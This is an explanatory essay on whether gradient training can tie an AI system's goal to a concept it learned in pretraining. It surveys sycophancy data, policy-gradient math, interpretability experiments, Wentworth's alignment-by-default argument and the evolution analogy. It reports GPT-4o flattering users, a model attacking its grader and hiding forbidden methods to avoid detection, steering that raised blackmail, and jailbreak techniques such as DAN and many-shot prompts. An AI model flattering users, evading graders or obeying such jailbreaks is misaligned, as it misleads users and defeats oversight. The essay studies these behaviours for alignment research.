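# Can Gradient Training Attach a Goal to a Concept the Network Has Already Learned?

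## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network trained to predict text learns many concepts, such as "tree", "French" and "honest". Developers then train the network further to behave in a particular way, usually as an assistant that answers questions. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, disagree about what this further training can do. Some think it can make a concept the network already has steer its behavior. Others think designers have little control over what ends up steering it.

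Suppose a language model has a concept of honesty, and its developers train it on answers scored by human raters. Every high-scoring answer is both honest and pleasing to the rater, because these raters ask only about things they have got right. For example, a programmer asks whether a working function works, and the model answers yes. Later, another programmer proudly shows the model a broken function. The model will point out the bug if honesty steers it, but praise the function if pleasing people does. The training data fit both responses equally well. Honesty and pleasing people are *rival concepts*, meaning that they favor the same actions on all the training data but different actions elsewhere. Situations unlike the training data, such as the second programmer's, are *off-distribution*.

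Real data contain a looser version of this tie. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) graded how agreeable the replies were in three collections of human preference judgments. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. It was often largest where agreeing was right. On valid factual claims, it was 14.5, 14.2 and 4.1 points, respectively. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that raters may therefore reward agreement for a good reason while the model still learns a general link between agreement and reward. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. In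 those cases there is no tie, because a reward built on those votes would favor pleasing the user over honesty.

### How training changes a network

A network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers inside it, its weights. Training runs the network on some data, scores the output, works out how a small change in each weight would alter the score, and shifts every weight slightly in the better direction. Then it does the same again, many times over. When a lower score is better, the score is a *loss*, and the procedure is *gradient descent*:

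$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for the list of slopes (one per weight) and $\eta$ for a small step size.

*Pretraining* is the first and longest stage of training. For a language model, the loss in this stage is low when the network gives a high probability to the word that comes next. *Fine-tuning* is any later training that changes how the pretrained network behaves. Developers sometimes add a stage between the two called *midtraining*, which is more pretraining on documents they have chosen.

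Fine-tuning can work by imitation or by reward, and commercial models usually get both. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the sequence behind ChatGPT. The company first trains the pretrained model to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses, these are rated using several signals, and an update makes the higher-rated ones more likely. The rating is called the *reward*. The same post explains how this went wrong in April 2025. An update to the model GPT-4o had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fueled their anger. The company's tests before launch had generally looked good, but it began withdrawing the update four days after the rollout started.

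Much reinforcement learning relies on a *policy gradient*, a rule that makes sampled actions likelier in proportion to how far their reward exceeds the average. In the simplest case the network gives each option $i$ a score $z_i$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If option $i$ earns reward $r_i$, the average reward is $\bar r = \sum_j \pi_j r_j$. Raising $z_i$ a little makes option $i$ likelier and every other option less likely. In symbols, $\pi_j$ changes at the rate $\pi_j(1-\pi_i)$ when $j=i$ and $-\pi_j\pi_i$ otherwise. Multiplying these rates by the rewards and adding them up gives the slope of the average reward, $\pi_i r_i - \pi_i \bar r$. The update follows:

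$$\Delta z_i = \eta\,\pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

Each option's score changes in proportion to its probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average reward. Suppose the model answers "it works" with probability 0.5, hedges with probability 0.3 and answers "it is broken" with probability 0.2, and the rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The average reward is then 0.65. Leaving out the step size, the three scores change by +0.175, −0.045 and −0.13, which sum to zero. If the model almost never produces an option, that option's score barely changes, however high its reward.

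In practice the model samples answers instead of working through every possible one. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) gives the resulting change in the score of a sampled answer $c$ as $\eta(1-\pi_c)A$, where the advantage $A$ is roughly how much better than average the answer did. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) proves that these sampled changes average out to probability times advantage, the same rule as above.

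The rule contains answers and rewards and nothing about reasons. Concepts come in because the scores are themselves products of the weights. A cartoon with two concepts makes the route visible. Let $h_i$ be how strongly the network represents answer $i$ as honest, let $p_i$ be how strongly it represents the answer as pleasing, and let the score be $z_i = w_h h_i + w_p p_i$. Gradient training then changes the weight on honesty by

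$$\Delta w_h = \eta \sum_i \pi_i\,(r_i-\bar r)\,h_i$$

The sum is the covariance of reward and honesty across the model's own answers, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. The weight on pleasing follows the same formula with $p_i$ in place of $h_i$. If the two concepts always move together in training, both weights grow. If the network represents pleasing with numbers twice as large, the weight on pleasing grows twice as fast. The designer did not set the scale of either representation. A real network has many layers and the arithmetic is messier, but Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a result of the same form for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users too readily. The direction in which behavior drifts depends on the covariance between endorsing the user's belief and the learned reward, measured on the model before reward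 training.

### Having a concept, depending on it, choosing it

A *concept* is an internal representation that the network uses for a category or property and that researchers can detect and sometimes alter. A system's *goal* is whatever feature of situations its choices reliably favor, including in situations unlike those it was trained on. *Attachment* occurs when training makes the network's behavior depend on a concept it already had.

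Arguments about attachment often run together three claims:

- **Possession:** the network has the concept.
- **Dependence:** training makes behavior depend on the concept.
- **Choice:** the designer can decide which concept that is.

There is good evidence that networks possess a concept of truth. *Representation Engineering* (2023) reported a consistent internal concept of truthfulness that researchers could read out and use to steer a model. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a concept exists before fine-tuning. They averaged a network's internal activity over true statements, subtracted the average over false ones, and called the result the truthfulness direction. A direction taken from the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B separated true from false statements about cities with 95.9% accuracy in the fine-tuned version, compared with 94.7% for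 the fine-tuned model's own direction. Adding the pretrained direction to the fine-tuned model's activity also flipped its true-or-false judgments about as well as adding its own. But some directions that steer a fine-tuned model are not already in the pretrained one. Deleting the fine-tuned model's own direction for refusing harmful requests cut its refusals from 98% to 1%, while deleting the pretrained model's refusal direction left them at 95%.

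A system can have a concept of truth without being honest, because it can represent the facts well and still report something else. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines a truthful answer as one that matches the facts and an honest answer as one that reports what is most probable under the system's own model of the world.

The clearest evidence here for dependence concerns deference. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found that a small set of attention heads, components that move information from one word's position to another's, carries a user's stated opinion into the model's answer. Seven of the ten strongest were also among the ten strongest in the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, before any fine-tuning. In the fine-tuned model, the top ten had more than twice the effect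 on the answer that the same heads had before, while the heads that retrieve answers in general had hardly changed. Training had made the model's behavior depend more heavily on a mechanism it already had. This is dependence without choice, since presumably nobody at Meta, which makes Llama, set out to strengthen deference to wrong opinions.

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) reports a more favorable case, in which the designers got roughly the concept they wanted. Fine-tuning a model on one set of facts made it more truthful on topics absent from that set, as one would expect if the training had attached to a general concept of a truthful speaker.

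Choice can fail at two points. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) named the two problems *outer alignment*, which is matching the loss or reward to what the designers intend, and *inner alignment*, which is matching the goal inside the trained system to that loss or reward. The thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o looks like an outer failure, because the users giving approval sometimes favored flattery. The proud programmer is an inner problem, because the designers would endorse every score in that training set.

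Perfect scoring during training does not guarantee an honest model. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, by the alignment research group ARC, poses the underlying problem of how to train a model to report what it knows when humans cannot check, for example that someone has tampered with a camera. Friedl and colleagues formalize this problem. In one of their examples, a model learns to label code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's labels. Even if every training label is right, the data fit both a model that predicts correctness and a model that predicts the engineer's verdict, which they call an evaluation simulator. The two models give different answers on bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every fully capable agent is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes none in training but would make some elsewhere, training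 may still produce an evaluation simulator, provided the procedure does not favor any of the agents that do equally well on the training data.

Much hangs on that proviso. Gradient descent starts from one particular pretrained network and moves in small steps, so there is no obvious reason for it to be indifferent. What the network learned beforehand could break the tie in either direction, and the main positions differ over how far a designer can count on that:

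- John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gives about a 10% chance in *Alignment By Default* (2020) that ordinary training will latch onto a ready-made concept of human values, because using that concept is an easy way to score well.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that even an exact and simple loss does not produce an inner goal to match, though he calls none of the difficulties impossible given a century of retries.
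- Proponents of shard theory hold that reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it, so that the concepts active at that moment matter more than the reward's definition.
- The argument of Center on Long-Term Risk's *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* is that reward pins down a model's motives far less than its actions, which is dangerous and also leaves developers room to shape the motives.

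### Three tests of attachment

**The disagreement test** puts the trained system in situations where rival concepts favor different actions. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent's path shows whether "door" or "red" had become the goal. Brown and Young (2026) ran this kind of test with more than 100 training sequences and more than 250 environments outside the training data, and found that salient features drive how agents generalize. The test is easy to run and needs no access to the network's internals. But it only separates the concepts somebody thought to compare, so an agent that heads for red objects may be following brightness instead.

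**The alteration test** changes the internal representation and checks whether behavior follows. Chen and colleagues took factual questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly until the user stated a wrong answer. They then replaced the output of four heads with what those heads had produced when the user stated no opinion, and the share of answers that followed the user fell from 100% to 13.5%. Eight of the ten strongest heads were the same when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, which suggests that the heads do not merely copy a letter or a word. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", the strongest heads were largely different, with only four in common, so deference in this model does not depend on a single representation. Partial results are harder to interpret. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which measures honesty separately from accuracy, includes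 an attempt to push models' internal representations toward honesty, which made the models lie less but did not stop them from lying. Either other concepts also affected the behavior, or the intervention changed only part of the right one.

**The prior-learning test** keeps the fine-tuning fixed and varies what the network learned beforehand. If identical fine-tuning produces different goals in two copies of a network, the fine-tuning data alone did not determine the goal, and a designer can influence it by controlling the earlier stage. Brown and Young found a similar effect in agents that learned several tasks in sequence, where goals from early training could persist and influence later ones. As a control, both copies must also be tested on the same questions without the fine-tuning. If they already behave differently, the earlier stage may have produced the behavior by itself, and the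 fine-tuning may not have attached a goal to anything.

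## Wentworth's 2020 proposal for alignment by default

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth imagines deep learning continuing on its 2020 course, with more data, more computing power and researchers keeping whatever works. He sees a slim chance that this would produce an AI that pursues human values, and that chance depends on training the AI first on prediction and then on human feedback.

### From prediction to a concept of values

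A computer model that tracked every molecule in a group of people would predict everything they do, including what they do because of their values, so in one sense it would contain those values. But nobody could tell a machine to promote them, because nobody could say which patterns of molecules they are. Doing so would require what Wentworth calls the *embedding*, the mapping from a high-level thing, such as a value, to the parts of the model that represent it. Any good enough predictor of people contains their values somewhere, but the hard part is finding the embedding, which better prediction does not supply.

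Likewise, a molecule-by-molecule model of a forest has no part that stands for "tree". But networks trained only to predict do develop such a part, often a single neuron or a direction in the activity of a few neurons, and this happens across many designs and datasets.

Wentworth argues that "tree" is a *natural abstraction*, a concept that summarizes whatever matters at a distance. Someone across a field can detect a tree's height but not the exact position of each cell, because the random motion of the air in between obscures that detail. A molecular simulation doesn't need summaries because it tracks every molecule. A network has far too little capacity for that, so it needs summaries to predict well, and different networks should learn much the same ones.

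Wentworth argues that networks can represent human values simply, even though evolution assembled those values from assorted rules of thumb that happened to help our ancestors reproduce. He compares them to trees, which are also an evolutionary jumble but which networks represent simply. He expects "human" to be a natural abstraction like "tree", and values to be one component of it, as a branching pattern is one component of "tree". He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems, including neural networks, end up with a simple embedding of human values. His largest doubt was whether properties of things, such as values, work the same way as the things themselves.

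### The reuse step and its window

Developers next train on a record of what people want, such as ratings. This record is only a proxy for human values, because raters miss things and enjoy flattery. A learner that fits the ratings perfectly has learned to predict raters, which makes it what Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator. Wentworth hopes the learner never gets that far. It already has a concept of human values and can score well immediately by using it, whereas it would still have to build a model of how the ratings were produced.

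This works only if the feedback is good enough to favor the values concept over cruder rules, but too noisy for the learner to gain by modeling how people collected it. Wentworth warns that there may be no level of feedback quality that meets both conditions.

An example with invented numbers shows how extra data can close it. Suppose the learner picks the rule that gives the shortest complete description of the ratings. That description has two parts: the bits needed to state the rule, and the bits needed to record where the rule gets the ratings wrong. For a rule of length $k$ that is wrong on a fraction $q$ of $n$ ratings, the total is

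$$C(n) = k + n\,H(q), \qquad H(q) = -q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

Three rules compete:

- "Longer answers are better" takes 5 bits to state and is wrong on 20% of ratings.
- The values concept takes 20 bits, because the network already has it and the learner only has to point to it. It is wrong on 10%, the cases where raters misjudge.
- A model of the raters takes 500 bits, because the learner has to build it. It is wrong on only 5%.

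| Number of ratings | "Longer is better" | Values concept | Rater model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | **19 bits** | 29 bits | 506 bits |
| 1,000 | 727 bits | **489 bits** | 786 bits |
| 10,000 | 7,224 bits | 4,710 bits | **3,364 bits** |

The values concept scores best between about 60 and 2,600 ratings. Beyond that, the rater model's greater accuracy outweighs its extra length. If a fault also flips 30% of the ratings at random, the values concept scores best from about 450 ratings to about 23,500. Random noise delays the rater model's advantage but doesn't prevent it, because the noise obscures the raters' habits without removing them.

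The 500 bits matter even more. A network trained on internet text has read a great deal about examiners, reviewers and flatterers, so it may also have already learned a concept of what a rater would approve. If pointing to that concept takes 30 bits, there is no window. Without the added noise, the learner switches directly from "longer is better" to the rater model at about 57 ratings.

Gradient descent does not minimize the number of bits, and the outcome also depends on how strongly the network represents each concept. In 2020 the claim that reusing a concept is the easiest solution to learn was purely theoretical, though researchers have since measured how hard competing solutions are for fine-tuned language models to learn. The example also omits the case where a rival concept earns more reward, which changes the training signal.

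In a review of the post, alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy restated the argument without assuming that the learner is a neural network. In Kosoy's version, a learner sees many observations but few labels. A complicated labeling rule would normally take many labels to learn, but a few are enough if the rule is simple to state given what the learner already knows about the world. Kosoy found this promising as a deliberate technique, but pointed out that it still requires some labels. Some assumption also has to connect those labels to human values, and that assumption can be wrong.

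Wentworth put the chance that the reuse step works at 10 to 20%, given a simple embedding. Multiplying by his 70% chance of a simple embedding gives 7 to 14%, in line with his overall short-term estimate of about 10%. He suggested perhaps half that in the long term, when the aligned AI would have to design aligned successors. He expected most training objectives to fail because even a little data would be enough to distinguish them from human values. He hoped developers would try many objectives and keep the AIs that seemed to behave well. But this favors AIs that look good to the people judging them, and he expected that kind of deception to be the main failure.

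### Whether "human values" is the right concept

In a long comment under the post, Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, agreed with much of this account of concepts but doubted how much it would help. He considered whether Wentworth had described a workable route to an aligned superintelligence, rather than what would happen by default.

Byrnes agreed that different learners arrive at many of the same concepts. Brains and image networks both have the concept "tree", and neither seems to have "head or thumb but not any other body part". He attributed this to the learners as well as the world. Both kinds of learner expect patterns to recur, to occupy a limited stretch of space and time, and to consist of smaller patterns close together. He thought these expectations were so useful that future learners would share them. He also suggested that naturalness is a matter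 of degree. People can form the concept "head or thumb", but it would rarely occur to them when they look at something, whereas "tree" comes to mind at once.

A few examples are enough to identify a prominent concept. If someone who doesn't speak your language points to one power outlet and then another, you will assume they mean power outlets, not "places that one should avoid touching with a screwdriver". In Wentworth's story, a few labeled examples identify human values in the same way. This seems less likely to work when two prominent concepts fit the examples, as in the case of the proud programmer.

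Byrnes then distinguished two meanings of "human values". The first is what an ideal philosopher would conclude after humanity had reflected for a very long time. He doubted that this is a natural abstraction, because he could see ten examples of it without recognizing what they were examples of. The second is whatever people mean by the phrase. A system that learns from human language would pick up that concept even if the natural abstraction hypothesis were false. Developers also might not need labeled examples, since they could feed in the words "human values" and see which neurons respond. Byrnes expected this method to fail, and thought that using labeled examples would probably fail too.

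Successfully attaching an AI's goal to the everyday concept of human values would still leave a problem, because that concept is full of contradictions. Byrnes did not want to live with an AI that maximized "human values" as the average YouTube video uses the term. He predicted that it would produce a lot of performative virtue and little improvement to the world.

He kept the post's idea of building an AI's motivation out of abstract concepts, such as advancing human flourishing, following human norms or trying to do what its programmer wants. He called this a central ingredient in the safety stories he found most plausible. But developers would still have to choose the right concepts and point to them, detect when a concept breaks down in unfamiliar situations, and work out how to test the system in a sandbox. He thought 10% was much too high. If the approach did succeed, he expected it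 would be because people had solved these problems by trial and error while AI advanced slowly, so he wanted people to start working on them right away.

Wentworth replied that he was fairly confident that the *inputs* to human values (the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people) are natural abstractions. He conceded that he was much less confident about values themselves, for the reasons Byrnes gave. He later added that practically everyone he had discussed the post with had missed this distinction, and that cultures differ far more over values than over what counts as a tree. The misreading is understandable, because the post's 70% figure is for a simple embedding of human values themselves.

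The clarification weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it. Wentworth told Kosoy that values only need to take little extra information to specify in a system that has already learned many natural abstractions. In the invented example, the 20 bits would increase. If they rose to 100, the window without added noise would shrink to between about 375 and 2,190 ratings.

There may also be several natural concepts close to "human values". *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* answers that an AI will use the most natural of them. But its author guesses that this concept would be something like a minimal summary of what underlies the values people would be happy for a powerful system to optimize, rather than those values themselves. That leaves open whether optimizing the summary would be safe.

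### The worry that a machine's concepts are alien

The proposal fails much earlier if an advanced AI does not think in human concepts. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, traces most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky to this point. If "human" has no short and faithful translation into the AI's terms, an AI that cares about keeping humans around will care about its own version of "human", and might replace us with something that fits that version and takes fewer resources. Wentworth puts the chance that AI will not think in human concepts at about 10 to 20%, and says that a 99% chance of doom would be reasonable in that case.

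Yudkowsky gave a more specific answer in the comments. He would not be surprised to find a distinct concept of electrons inside an AI, but he expects larger mismatches in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind doing the thinking. "Easy to understand" is an example, because it depends on what takes that mind effort. An AI that has nothing like effort might instead sort problems by which methods work on them. Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective.

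Another commenter replied that predicting people requires modeling what goes on inside them anyway. Treating people as if they pursue goals is an efficient way to predict them, so their values should appear fairly explicitly in the AI's model. This seems right for language models, which learn from text where people constantly explain what they want. But the same commenter saw little reason to expect the AI's own goals to have much to do with its representation of human values.

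Yudkowsky also doubted that machine learning can robustly point an AI in any direction its builders intend, even if the AI has the right concept, and guessed that this was the larger disagreement. Wentworth replied that it wasn't, because he does not expect machine learning to do this either. He gave "retargeting the search" as one example of what he is hopeful about. In this technique, researchers would find the process a network uses to search for plans and aim it directly at a chosen concept. Wentworth, who proposed alignment by default, is therefore close to the skeptics on whether gradient training can reliably attach a goal.

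In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he thinks alien motives need not be fatal. He grants that the concern has force but is less worried than Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, especially about AIs of intermediate ability. In his view, developers do not have to give AIs long-term goals that the developers would be happy to see optimized to the extreme. If he is right, a concept that only roughly matches ours could be good enough for many purposes.

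### Arguments from current language models

Wentworth wrote before chatbots were in wide use. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2025) argues from experience with them that AIs are basically coming to do what people intend. Garriga-Alonso says they seem nice and somewhat naive, and asks why they would suddenly start thinking about taking over when they never have, even though the idea is in their training data. This is some evidence for alignment by default, but an AI would behave well in ordinary use whether training had attached its goal to a concept of human values or to a model of its raters.

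The Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI and philosophy, published a more detailed case in 2026 under nearly the same title as Wentworth's, *Alignment By Default?*. It argues that learning to predict human text requires absorbing the norms in it, such as what a promise commits someone to or what counts as an excuse. Pretraining therefore leaves a "normative prior", a rough sense of what people do and what counts as reasonable. Fine-tuning selects from this prior, so it does not have to create norms from nothing.

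Some of the evidence fits the proposal. In a March 2026 comparison cited in the Cosmos essay, pretrained models predicted human decisions in repeated strategic games better than their fine-tuned versions did, by a ratio of nearly 10 to 1, but the fine-tuned versions did better in one-shot games. Anthropic also found a pattern of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that corresponds to desperation, and traced such patterns largely to pretraining. Strengthening the desperation pattern made the model blackmail people more often in a test. This is good evidence that behavior can depend on an inherited concept, although a designer would be unlikely to choose this one.

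The essay accepts that models inherit the whole range of human behavior. Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April 2026, attacked another model that was grading its work. It also sometimes reached an answer by a forbidden method, then solved the problem again by a permitted one to avoid detection. The essay interprets this as a desperate professional cutting corners rather than a model pursuing an alien goal. That may be right, but fine-tuning still has to pick the honest professional over the desperate one, and a shared stock of human norms does not settle which it will pick. The essay says its view would be refuted if pretrained models showed no human-like response to how a prompt is framed, or if developers could align an agent just as easily without any human data. These findings would test whether pretraining contributes anything, but not whether designers can choose what fine-tuning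 selects.

Jérémy Andreoletti argues against this view in *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* (February 2026). A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. People have jailbroken models by translating a harmful request into Zulu, putting it in the past tense, encoding it, hiding it inside a data file or showing the model hundreds of invented examples of compliance. Users keep finding new jailbreaks after developers patch the old ones.

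Andreoletti considers only blatantly harmful requests, such as asking for a nerve agent recipe. No rater ever scored that recipe as a good answer, so the training signal was right. The models apparently know such requests are harmful, even while jailbroken, and companies have every incentive to fix the problem. The rule "Don't help people cause obvious serious harm" is also simple and common in the training data. If alignment by default works in any case, it should work in this one. Andreoletti concludes that the models learned narrow stand-ins for the rule, which produce refusals on prompts like those in training but fail on others.

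Some critics reply that jailbreaks are examples of misuse. *Stop posting prompt injections on Twitter and calling it "misalignment"* (2023) notes that the user is working hard to get the bad output, and that we do not expect kitchenware to resist its owner. People don't reliably resist manipulation either, since con artists regularly trick them into acting against their values. This is a fair defense against the charge that models want to cause harm, but it is weaker support for the claim that they reliably care about preventing it.

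A commenter on Andreoletti's post argued that some jailbroken models have sound values but poor judgment. In a well-known trick, the user claims that a late grandmother used to sing a napalm recipe as a lullaby and asks to hear it again. If the story were true, repeating the recipe would do little harm. The trick works by giving the model a moral reason to comply, so it only works on a model that responds to moral reasons. Another commenter objected that strings of gibberish also jailbreak models, and gibberish cannot persuade a model of anything. Only the gibberish jailbreaks clearly support Andreoletti's argument.

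The same defender of the models pointed out that a language model can play many characters. A prompt that tells it to be "DAN", who can "Do Anything Now", replaces the helpful assistant with another character, possibly without changing the assistant's values. Andreoletti answered that what matters is whether the whole model is safe. Alignment by default would require that it be easy both to train an aligned character and to keep that character in charge. Andreoletti takes jailbreaks as strong evidence that the assistant does not stay in charge, and weaker evidence that its own values are not robust. The defender agreed that current models fail to keep the assistant in charge, but pointed to progress on stabilizing it.

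Andreoletti's "narrow stand-ins" correspond to the lower edge of Wentworth's window, where the data are too limited to favor the values concept over a crude rule such as "refuse requests that look like these". Du and colleagues' deletion experiment also suggests that fine-tuning itself built much of Llama's refusal mechanism. Wentworth expected most training objectives to fall outside the window, so jailbreaks are weaker evidence against his 10% estimate than against the claim that alignment is easy.

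## What natural selection suggests about controlling inner goals

Jailbreaks suggest that training can leave a model with crude stand-ins for the rule its developers intended. Skeptics cite human evolution as a much older example. Natural selection favored traits that helped our ancestors pass on their genes, but people ended up wanting many other things.

That one thing is *inclusive genetic fitness*, an organism's success at spreading its genes. It counts the organism's own offspring plus any extra offspring its help lets relatives have, with each relative weighted by relatedness. The weight for a full sister is one half, because she has a 50% chance of sharing any gene variant you carry. If an act costs you $c$ offspring and gives relative $j$ an extra $b_j$, selection favors the act when

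$$\sum_j r_j b_j > c$$

where $r_j$ is the relatedness. Giving up one child so that your sister can raise three more passes this test, since 1.5 is more than 1. Giving up one so that she can raise one more fails it.

People don't try to maximize their genetic fitness. They pursue food, sex, status and children, and they use contraception. Nate Soares (2022), in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, imagines an offer to kill you and use your atoms for something that spreads your genes as effectively as possible. A fitness maximizer would accept at once. Loving their children is the closest people come to caring about fitness, but Soares doubts that parents would stop loving a child who gave up having a genome.

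One commenter on *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* argued that sperm banks pay donors, whereas men who cared about fitness would pay the banks. Another replied that banks accept only 1 to 10% of applicants, and that their abstinence rules make it harder to find a partner. This weakens the example a little, but few men try to donate.

### Yudkowsky's argument from selection

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, the 2022 list on MIRI's website, turns this history into an argument about AI. Point 16 and the points around it come to this:

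1. Selection scored ancestral humans strictly on fitness, an exact and simple measure, and on nothing else.
2. Humans still do not explicitly pursue fitness.
3. No other known process of optimization has produced a general intelligence, so this is the only precedent.
4. The cause was not peculiar to biology. A search of limited power finds ways of scoring well that don't involve caring about the score before it finds any that do.
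5. Therefore, training an AI hard on an exact loss will not give it a goal that matches the loss and keeps matching off-distribution.

In points 21 and 22, Yudkowsky explains why he expects abilities to carry over to new situations better than goals do. Training corrects false beliefs because they produce bad predictions, but it has no error to correct when a goal scores well in training and goes wrong only elsewhere. He also thinks that general competence has a simple core, which optimization tends to find, and that alignment has no such core. So human reasoning carried over to Moon landings while human motives drifted away from fitness. This gap opened late, after a burst of technology that included contraception. An AI could likewise seem aligned until shortly before it became dangerous.

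Yudkowsky's points 17 and 19 bear most directly on whether a designer can choose the concept. He says nobody has a general method for putting a chosen property inside a network, as opposed to shaping its outputs. He also says nobody knows how to give a network goals about particular things in the world rather than about its inputs and rewards. Human motives do partly concern the outside world, but he doesn't think anyone could rely on such an accident.

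Yudkowsky and Soares repeated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), a review by the economist Robin Hanson for Overcoming Bias, gives ice cream, sucralose and sex with contraception as examples of things people like that would have been hard to predict from knowing how selection works. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares explained that technology turned a small mismatch between what people pursued and what helped them into a large one. A taste for sugar and fat led people to eat healthily until they invented foods like Oreos and Doritos.

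### Whether fitness was ever the target

Some critics reject the premise that selection aimed at fitness. Kaj Sotala argues in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* that, as far as the analogy holds, AIs should be much more likely to do what training selected them to do. A commenter on the post replied that selection in a cold place favors both long fur and fitness. If the animals move somewhere warm, selection favors short fur but still favors fitness. Selection for fur length and selection for fitness are therefore, to some extent, two descriptions of one process.

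AI training has the same ambiguity. Raters reward particular answers, and "honesty" is the designer's summary of what those answers have in common. Alex Turner, one of the originators of shard theory, pointed out that ancestral history fits two rival concepts equally well, "spread your genome" and "spread whatever pattern of information makes you up". Soares had granted in his essay that evolution cannot want either one, but he did not find this reassuring, because an AI could be just as dismissive of its makers' muddled wishes.

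*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* goes further and counts humans as a success for evolution. Some people seem to pursue something like fitness deliberately, and their genes would spread if the species' other motives stopped producing enough children. That may be true of a species over many generations, but it doesn't help a designer who needs one particular system to have the right goal.

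### A target that no ancestral mind could represent

Quintin Pope, who helped develop shard theory, raised a more damaging objection in a comment on Soares's essay. He argued that people could not robustly pursue fitness without a concept of it, which ancestral humans never had. Selection therefore could not favor reward circuitry that made people value fitness. It would be an enormous coincidence if the circuitry that made them value sex and family also made them value fitness once somebody discovered the concept. An AI, by contrast, will presumably have a concept of human values during its training.

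Yudkowsky himself described this gap in knowledge in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). Nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century. An agent that tried to maximize it without detailed knowledge of what leads to reproductive success would have failed badly, so a simple liking for fatty food worked better. But his main explanation is that selection cannot redesign a whole mind at once, even though genes could in principle have supplied both the concept and the knowledge. Animals already learned from rewards for things like eating and mating. When hominid brains became able to plan, the easy change was for them to plan for those same rewards.

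Our ancestors developed drives first, elaborate planning later, and the concept of fitness last. A language model, by contrast, has many of its concepts before fine-tuning starts, so evolution was not a test of whether training can attach a goal to a concept that has already been learned.

James Payor, another commenter, argued that our ancestors did have concepts close to fitness, such as having many descendants or the power of their family. Pope replied that these are not fitness itself, and that people are indeed more likely to value them than fitness. If so, human evolution mildly supports the idea that goals form around whatever concepts are available. But people also came to value sugar, sex and status, so having a concept close to fitness did not prevent other goals from forming.

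Skeptics often reply that people now have the concept of fitness and still don't care about it. *Thou Art Godshatter* also observes that we learn about evolution and see no fun in obsessing over our genes. This shows that knowing what an optimization process rewarded does not make a mind pursue it, so a model won't necessarily be good just because it understands goodness. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), part of the book's online supplement, applies the point to language models. A model can predict what friendly people will say without becoming friendly, just as it can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk.

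The reply does not show what happens when training rewards a mind that already has the concept. Someone who first reads about reproductive fitness at twenty already has strong drives, and the brain does not reward raising fitness as such. Another of Soares's commenters expects selection to favor a direct desire for children now that contraception exists, but selection has had only a few generations to do so. A fair test would require many generations of selection among people who understood fitness from childhood.

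### Selection changes genomes, training changes the network

Pope and Turner also object that selection and gradient training act on different things. Selection changes the genome, which sets up a brain's learning process and initial reward system, and the brain then forms its values within a lifetime. Gradient descent changes the weights that produce the AI's choices. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) estimates that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection makes one. In the earlier comment, Pope compared shaping values through the genome to landing a plane at a particular airport when all you can do is shape the fuselage at takeoff, without knowing where the airport is.

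As *One very crucial advantage we have over evolution* notes, developers can also choose an AI's training data and decide how to reward each action, which evolution could not do. The philosopher William MacAskill, whom CPAML quotes, adds that evolution was not trying to make beings that maximize fitness in unfamiliar environments, whereas developers will be trying to do the equivalent. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* therefore compares training to breeding, where a breeder who dislikes the puppies can change which dogs to mate.

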